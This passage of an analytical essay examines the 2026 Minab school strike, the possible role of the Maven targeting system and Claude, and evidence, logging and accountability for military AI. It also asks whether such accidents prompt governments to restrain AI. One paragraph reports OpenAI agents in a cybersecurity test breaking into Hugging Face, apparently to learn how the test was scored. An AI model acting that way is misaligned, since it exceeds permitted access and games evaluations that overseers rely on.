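
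In the panel's original text, the phrase "suffered significant casualties" almost certainly refers to the retreating soldiers' Pantsir air-defence systems, which are mentioned immediately before it. The Verge's article took it to refer to the soldiers themselves. The passage does not attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2, with or without a pilot.

Witnesses could not have determined whether the drones in Libya were operating autonomously because, as Kallenborn put it, a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Wreckage is more useful if the hardware rules out a pilot, as the missing antennas did for Russia's new Molniya drones, or if the computer survives with readable memory. An army can make the memory unreadable by encrypting it. Whoever launched the drones presumably knew which mode they were in, but the panel got little help from the governments involved.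 It complained that Turkey, which supplied the Kargu-2, had not given detailed answers to its questions about arms transfers.

### Several causes and a supplier who can't see

Investigators can overlook software because they find another cause first. At Minab, the outdated entry in the target database explained so much that officials told The New York Times within two weeks that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. They may have been right, but it was early to be confident. According to Gizmodo's summary of the same report, investigators did "not yet fully understand" how the bad information had been passed along. If Maven contributed, it most likely did so at that stage, by passing on the error while removing a check.

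Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school for a military target is too narrow, because AI can also amplify existing failures. This seems correct, but AI's part is harder to prove in such cases. If software accurately copies a false label, investigators won't find a malfunction in its records, so they also need evidence about the people who used it.

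The company that made the model may know no more than anyone else about its part in an accident. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of the Minab strike that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", but also that the principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) calls these statements difficult to reconcile. They are consistent if Amodei was relying on how Maven normally works, since a person approves its strikes whatever Claude has contributed. But that approval doesn't show what information Claude gave that person, or whether the information was wrong.

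Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it has no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying this because it was contesting the claim that it might sabotage military systems, but the statement is plausible, since an outside company would not normally have access to a classified network.

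This means Anthropic can't investigate a suspected fault the way a carmaker can after a crash, or check whether its next model has the same fault. A lawsuit is also unlikely to force the information out. Crootof (2026) notes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that military contractors are shielded from product liability and that the law gives civilians no remedy for accidental harm in war.

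### Who takes the blame

When only one organisation holds the records, its officials can choose which cause to stress. They can blame software to protect commanders, or blame old data and careless operators to protect a valuable programme. Russia's account of Flight 8243 stressed unspecified technical failures, while Iran's account of Flight 752 stressed the launcher crew's mistakes.

The explanation for Minab changed from human error in March to over-reliance on Maven in September. This doesn't prove bad faith, because investigators learn more over time and different officials may have spoken to the press. Crootof predicted in April that people would be tempted to blame the technology if AI turned out to have played a role. She thinks this would be a mistake, since the Pentagon designed the targeting process and had scrapped policies meant to prevent such errors and cut the jobs of the people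 who carried out those policies. The previous administration had hired about 166 people for that work.

Blame may also fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system instead of a person.

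One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, but it was losing water through a stuck valve. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A pipe that clogged that night had been causing problems for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Newspapers mostly reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage hid the role of designers, managers and regulators.

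An officer who approves a Maven target could end up in the same position. Suppose the officer has six minutes to decide, sees a high-confidence recommendation, and can't tell that the underlying record is ten years old. Saying that a human made the decision would be accurate but would explain almost nothing about the accident.

Rules that assign responsibility can reduce this problem or make it worse. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Australia's policy, under which every AI-enabled military function must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who cannot transfer accountability to a technology. If that officer is junior and can't inspect the system, the policy puts the blame for the system's failures on them. But it also requires the armed forces to document each delegation of authority, which should help investigators trace responsibility up the chain of command.

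Elish's pattern, in which the operator takes the blame, does not always hold. The Pentagon punished nobody for the drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians in August 2021.

Even a published inquiry may not settle what a machine did. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled Iran Air Flight 655 as a fighter and that the crew of the USS Vincennes deferred to it. Other scholars cite the same accident as a case of the crew trusting the machine too little. Admiral Crowe's 1988 review supports neither account.

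### What incident databases count

Public databases, which researchers often use to find out how frequently AI causes harm, have the same problem with evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event. AI then summarises each event and explains whether it is an "incident", in which AI has led to harm, or a "hazard", in which it plausibly could.

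At least four of the monitor's entries cover the strike on the school. The entry dated 13 March describes Maven as having a "central role" in selecting targets in Iran. The OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* states that Maven directly contributed to the strike, and calls it an incident. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026), from June, also calls it an incident, "despite uncertainty about the exact use" of Claude.

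The fourth entry, the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), contradicts itself. Its summary states that an AI system, reportedly Claude, caused the error that killed 165 to 180 civilians, but the entry classes the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred. The same explanation appears word for word in the classification of a news article about Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The software seems to have grouped articles about the lawsuit with one about the strike, then taken the summary from the strike article and the classification from a lawsuit article.

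The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. The standard in the June entry is also very low, since the use of AI in an operation that harmed civilians is enough to make it an AI incident. Every strike in the Iran war that killed a civilian could then be an AI incident, as long as Maven was used in the campaign.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* is worded more carefully, describing a "purportedly" AI-enabled system that was "reportedly implicated". But anyone counting entries would still count it the same as a case in which AI's role is certain.

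These databases can also miss incidents. A monitor that relies on news reports could not have listed Barisha as an AI incident before 2026, because no news report about it had mentioned Maven. Counts of military AI incidents are therefore likely to include famous strikes where AI's role is doubtful and leave out obscure ones where AI was involved. A count might rise because there are more accidents, or just because more reporters are asking about AI.

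### The event comes out before the mechanism

Despite secrecy, much about the Minab strike became public within two weeks. On 4 March, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) discussed a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command had used Claude in the Iran strikes. On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the Minab strike was "done by Iran". The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk hitting beside the school, according to ProPublica. On 11 March, 11 days after the strike, The New York Times reported that military investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible.

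But nine months after the strike, the public still doesn't know what Maven displayed about the school. A strike leaves craters, debris and bodies, which people can record with phones or commercial satellites. Traces of the software's part are mainly inside a classified system, and few people have seen them. At Barisha, too, the survivor's account took weeks to come out, while Maven's part took years.

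Minab was also unusually easy to investigate. Only one country in the war had that type of missile, the Iranian government wanted the world to see the damage, and American officials talked to reporters. If an army's software wrongly selected one or two people at a time as targets over several months, there might be no single event to investigate. An army that accidentally killed its own civilians would have strong reason to hide the site as well as the software.

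An accident that killed 100 people at once would probably become known within days, and the country responsible within weeks. If that country had a free press, leaks might well produce a plausible account of AI's role within a year. Solid proof could take much longer, or never come. The known cases may make AI's role look easier to uncover than it is, since nobody can count the cases that stayed secret.

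### How air-crash inquiries differ

Civil aviation investigators often learn about software's role in an accident much faster. After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, searchers recovered the flight data recorder within three days, and Boeing told airlines about its MCAS software within two weeks. At Minab, reporters took about that long just to establish whose missile it was.

After an American airstrike, the military usually investigates itself, controls the evidence and decides what to publish. Civilian air crashes in the United States are investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines and of the agency that regulates them. The manufacturer provides technical help but does not control the findings. Under international rules, an air-crash inquiry is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Investigators should complete a preliminary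 report within 30 days and publish a final report within a year if possible, though many take longer.

Some military inquiries are very informative. The RAF board that investigated the Tornado shootdown published the flaws in Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles. But the board had a strong motive to find out what had happened because the dead were British airmen, and it had less reason to protect the system because the weapon belonged to an ally. A foreign farm worker like Barakat has no comparable organisation acting for him.

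Civil investigation rules also work badly when a state shoots down an airliner. Iran led the investigation of Flight 752 because the plane crashed in Iran, although Iran's own forces had fired the missiles. The plane's flight recorders could help show what happened on board, but not what the launcher's crew saw on their screen.

### Logs and outside investigators

*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, suggests fitting automated systems with something like an aircraft's black box. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, outputs and rejected plans, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

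For a decision-support system like Maven, the log should also record what each user saw, how old the underlying intelligence was, how long the user spent on the target, and which settings were in use. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) notes that planners can choose which datasets such a platform uses, and that it can flag the age of data. A log of these settings could show whether somebody had switched those warnings off.

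Records of AI's part in each strike would need little storage. Even at a gigabyte per target, records for the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war would take up 13 terabytes, which fits on one or two hard drives. Small autonomous drones are harder to keep records for because they destroy their own logs and may have no radio link. An army could still record each drone's software version, mode and permitted targets before launch. For the Kargu-2, a record of the mode would have answered most of the question of whether it attacked autonomously.

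A log also has to be hard to alter. Each entry can include a short code calculated from all the earlier entries, so that changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. If an outside body regularly receives the latest code, the army can't secretly rewrite the log. But this only protects what the software recorded, and the army can still refuse to hand over the log.

Investigators need the software as well. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes a rule in the European Union's AI Act that requires companies to investigate serious incidents and to inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings. The Act exempts military systems, and the rule doesn't specify which records an investigation should use. An army could hardly stop using or updating its targeting software during a war, but it could save a copy of the software and its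 data after any strike that may have killed civilians.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes giving legislatures a legal right to this evidence by a fixed deadline. The paper, which is mainly about cyber operations that AI starts, separates three questions about an incident, namely which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answers to all three would still not show whether Maven was among the causes at Minab, so a legislature would have to ask specifically for the software's records.

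American lawmakers now have to use cruder methods. According to Amnesty International USA, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would limit Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation and two others about Yemen. That might get the Minab report published, but if the investigators never examined Maven's logs, the report won't include what was in them.

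The best argument against full publication is that an enemy could use the details. If a report explained which shapes a classifier mistakes for launchers, an enemy could build decoys to match, or use the same weakness to hide. Investigators with security clearances but no ties to the command responsible could examine the logs in secret and publish only whether an AI output contributed and which check failed. The public would have to trust them without seeing the evidence, so their independence would matter more than in an air-crash inquiry.

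## Would a military AI accident lead governments to restrain AI?

Some people who fear far more powerful AI hope that an early, smaller disaster will serve as a warning shot and lead people to act against the greater danger. A military accident is an obvious candidate because it can kill many people at once. Minab was probably such an accident. Nine months later, there is little sign that it has led any government to restrain AI, and part of the US military's response was to use more AI.

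### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In 2026, a group of people who want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, listed eight conditions an event would have to meet to bring about a halt. The event would have to be likely, and happen while there is still time to act. It would have to be visceral enough to shock people, and sudden, because people get used to harm that grows slowly. It would also have to be unexpected enough to make them reconsider their beliefs. People must blame AI for it (whether AI was responsible matters less), and they must turn against AI development instead of asking for better AI. Finally, somebody must have a policy ready, because governments in a crisis tend to adopt whatever proposal is already available.

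The group doubted that military uses of AI would meet these conditions. Armies adopted targeting software over many years and keep much of its use secret, so the public never had a single moment of shock. Armed robots are more frightening to watch, but people have gradually got used to them. Ukraine's defence ministry reported nearly 24,500 missions by ground robots in the first quarter of 2026, and the news mostly interested the defence industry. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties among its personnel by up to 30%, which gives people elsewhere a reason to want them for their own army. A government might see even a sudden leap in drone software as an opportunity to invest.

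These examples all involve military AI that works as intended, though, rather than accidents, so it isn't surprising that armies want more of it. Software that helps to kill the wrong people might provoke a different reaction.

With eight conditions to meet, any single accident also looks unlikely to lead to restraint. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of being met, an accident would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. But with ten such accidents, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one met them all. The conditions actually overlap, since a sudden event that kills children is nearly always visceral too. Later accidents could also have less effect because they would surprise people less.

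### How Minab measures up

| Condition | Did Minab meet it? |
|---|---|
| Likely | Yes, if Maven contributed, since it has already happened |
| Timely | Yes for rules on targeting software; unknown for superintelligence |
| Visceral | Yes; most of the dead were children |
| Sudden | Yes; it happened in one morning |
| Unexpected | Mostly no; mistaken bombings are familiar, and critics had long warned about AI targeting |
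| Blamed on AI | Partly; critics blamed AI at once, officials played this down within two weeks, and the blame returned in September |
| Turns people against AI development | Mostly no; the military added AI checks, and critics also blamed old data, staff cuts and commanders |
| Policy ready | Partly; diplomats had a draft on autonomous weapons, but Maven is not an autonomous weapon |

It was unclear from the start whether AI was to blame for the strike. Defense One (2026) reported in March that questions about AI had deepened after the strike, but said people misunderstood Claude's role in Maven. A government can hardly base a new law on a cause it hasn't confirmed, and the Pentagon has little reason to confirm that AI was a cause here.

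The mismatch in the last row may matter as much. A person approved the strike on Minab, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have affected any part of the process.

### What the strike changed

Members of Congress reacted quickly. In the second week of March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Pete Hegseth to ask how widely the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran and whether it would investigate Minab as a possible war crime, Albergotti reports. In a later letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked how analysts can report concerns about a target and what happens to the target after they do, and set a deadline of 14 August. The strike plainly prompted these letters, but Democrats were the minority in both chambers and could not compel an answer.

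The strike also led to a debate at the UN Human Rights Council, but the subject was the protection of children and schools in war rather than AI. Iran, China and Cuba requested the debate on 23 March, according to GCHRAGD's *HRC61 URGENT DEBATE ON PROTECTION OF CHILDREN AND EDUCATIONAL INSTITUTIONS* (2026), a notice from a Geneva human-rights centre.

The biggest practical change was at Central Command. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. These changes match the mistakes at Minab so closely that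 they were very probably a response to them.

The military does not seem to have rebuilt its human safeguards in the same way. In August, *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) still described the United States as retreating from its procedures for preventing and responding to civilian harm.

### What the strike did not slow down

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, three months after Minab, told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09. It continued the direction of Hegseth's January strategy. Developments Today, a little-known outlet, reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg also went ahead with making Maven a permanent programme, which all the armed services had to adopt by September. Officials briefed on the decision reportedly considered the targeting in Iran an improvement overall,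 even counting Minab. The plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command followed at the end of September.

The cause of an attempt at restraint in the Senate is harder to trace. On 11 June the Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill containing an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, that requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the amendment would write the 2023 version of the directive into law and effectively override the president's memorandum.

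They mention Minab as one reason for public attention to military AI, but do not report that Kelly acted because of it. The memorandum, issued six days before the vote, is at least as plausible a trigger. The directive also excludes software that isn't part of a weapon system, so writing it into law might not affect Maven. The bill was still in dispute on 12 November, when Democrats wanted to remove a separate provision on weapons technology (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

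### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. They left open whether the accord would be legally binding.

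Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations on limits, but the proposal failed and nations agreed only to more talks. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

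The timetable for this decision predates Minab. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group, reported that member states had scheduled two expert sessions for 2026 and a review conference for 16–20 November that year. Varella (2026) explains in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the experts were already working on elements of a possible agreement and that 2026 was the last year of their three-year mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had also set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

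The March session opened two days after the strike. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, argued for urgency, saying "We will be overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor, 2026). The strike may have added to alarm about AI in war, but the meeting would have taken place without it, and the US government still opposed binding rules afterward.

Supporters of a treaty could avoid opponents' vetoes by negotiating outside this forum, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries whose autonomous weapons matter most, joined neither ban.

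### Three lessons people could draw

People could reasonably conclude from Minab that the military should fix its data, that governments should restrict military AI, or that governments should slow the development of advanced AI in general. Evidence for one of these conclusions is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The case for fixing the data is the most direct. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that US forces had improved their targeting in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on nearby civilians. It said that reliance on outdated information would suggest a breakdown. Engineers also know how to fix an outdated database. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to a book that argues against building superintelligence, describes how NASA learned from the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA engineers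 traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. The wrong label on the Minab school is also a fault that people can find and correct.

Using more AI to check targets could be a sensible part of the fix, but it could also let more errors through if reviewers stop checking. Suppose a database contains 100 false entries and reviewers catch 50. Software that catches 90 would leave only ten even if the reviewers stopped checking, but software that catches 40 would leave 60. No public figures show how well Maven's new checks work. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence even before the strike, and they have more reason to rely on it now.

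The case for restricting military AI depends on whether Maven displaced a check that would have saved the school. If it did, better data would solve only part of the problem, since the next error might not come from the database. A legal analysis by Völkerrechtsblog argues that an army's legal duty to verify targets should include making sure that any decision-support software it uses is accurate and reliable. This fairly mild restriction would require testing but would not limit how many targets the software proposes.

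Single accidents have stopped civilian AI programmes. Albergotti gives the examples of Uber's self-driving cars and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that had to end its robotaxi service in San Francisco. Uber is the weaker example, because the company resumed testing within a year of its fatal crash and sold the unit only in 2020. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. No outside regulator issues a permit for Maven, so nobody could suspend it in the same way.

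### Is an accident evidence about misaligned AI?

The usual argument for slowing advanced AI is that developers may build a very capable system with a goal they did not intend and then be unable to stop it. Nothing known about Minab involves such a goal. If Maven recommended the school, it did so because a record labelled the building as military, and correcting that record would have prevented the recommendation.

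Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will have goals its developers can't control. An outdated database would cause a strike like the one in Minab just as often whether or not AI will have such goals, so the strike is no reason to change that estimate.

The strike is, however, some evidence about how carefully governments will use AI. Suppose the same person thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will deploy powerful AI without adequate checks, and that a disaster like Minab is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. After the strike, the person should raise that estimate to 75%. The ratio of three is invented, but the reported behaviour supports some increase. Commanders apparently ignored alerts about old intelligence, and the Pentagon cut the staff who might have caught the error and then kept its findings secret. Anyone who argues for slowing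 AI partly because governments are careless can fairly cite Minab as evidence of that carelessness.

An incident that kills nobody can be much better evidence about an AI's goals than a deadly one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The Future of Life Institute's 1 August newsletter, titled "The most urgent warning shot yet", covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI.

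*If Anyone Builds It* argues that a disaster clear enough to serve as a warning will almost necessarily come from a system much weaker than superintelligence. AI companies could then reply that the system failed because it was not smart enough, and that they should build a smarter one. The response to Minab fits this prediction quite well, although the added checks were for a particular database problem and Central Command had good reason to want them.

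Politicians do not always follow the evidence, though. The same page points out that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. A military accident could similarly lead to limits on advanced AI if enough officials already wanted those limits. This might please supporters of a slowdown, but a policy adopted for a poor reason could be easy to reverse once somebody pointed out that the reason was poor.

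### Crises that did produce rules

Dangerous military incidents have sometimes led to rules, even between enemies. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the Soviet ambassador sent his reports home by commercial telegram. People had proposed a direct link between the two governments for years, so a policy was ready. In June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a teleprinter link, the hotline, which opened that August. During the 1967 Middle East war, after Israel mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the area.

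The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement took longer. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The following year a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the agreement two years later. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

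A government can also restrain itself without a treaty. In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland, and scattered plutonium over the sea ice. The US Air Force almost immediately stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons on board. The flights were easy to give up because they had lost much of their value once the United States could rely on missiles.

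In all these cases, the governments that accepted limits were themselves in danger. A misunderstanding in 1962 could have destroyed Washington or Moscow, and either navy could lose a ship in the next collision. Each side also had something to offer in return, since a promise to keep clear works better if both navies make it. At Minab, all the known victims were in Iran, and American commanders had little reason to fear a similar strike on an American school. Iran also had no similar targeting system to limit in return.

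The earlier rules also asked little of governments, which didn't have to give up a weapon to install a teleprinter, and the faults those rules addressed were fairly obvious. Slowing down Maven would mean the United States losing some of the speed that its commanders value most, to prevent an error whose cause the Pentagon hasn't publicly explained.

The closest precedent for Minab is probably Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in September 1983, killing 269 people. The victims were foreign civilians, and the Soviet government at first denied responsibility. Within nine months, the members of the UN's civil aviation organisation adopted a treaty amendment prohibiting the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The danger was widely shared, because passengers from many countries had died and any country's airline could be next. But the amendment did not enter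 into force until 1998, and it did not prevent the shooting down of Flight 752 in 2020.

Rules that an administration imposes on its own forces can disappear even faster. The mistaken American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 and newspaper investigations of earlier strikes helped bring about a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme began in 2022, and the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that, had it continued, the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths in the following year.

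It may be too soon to judge Minab, since the naval agreement came five years after the Walker's collisions. Even so, an accident between two rivals with similar weapons would be more likely to produce rules. If an uncrewed American boat sank a Chinese ship by mistake and the two countries came close to war, both would have reason to agree on how far apart such boats must stay. That would be a useful limit on military AI, but neither country would need to slow its development of more advanced AI to comply.
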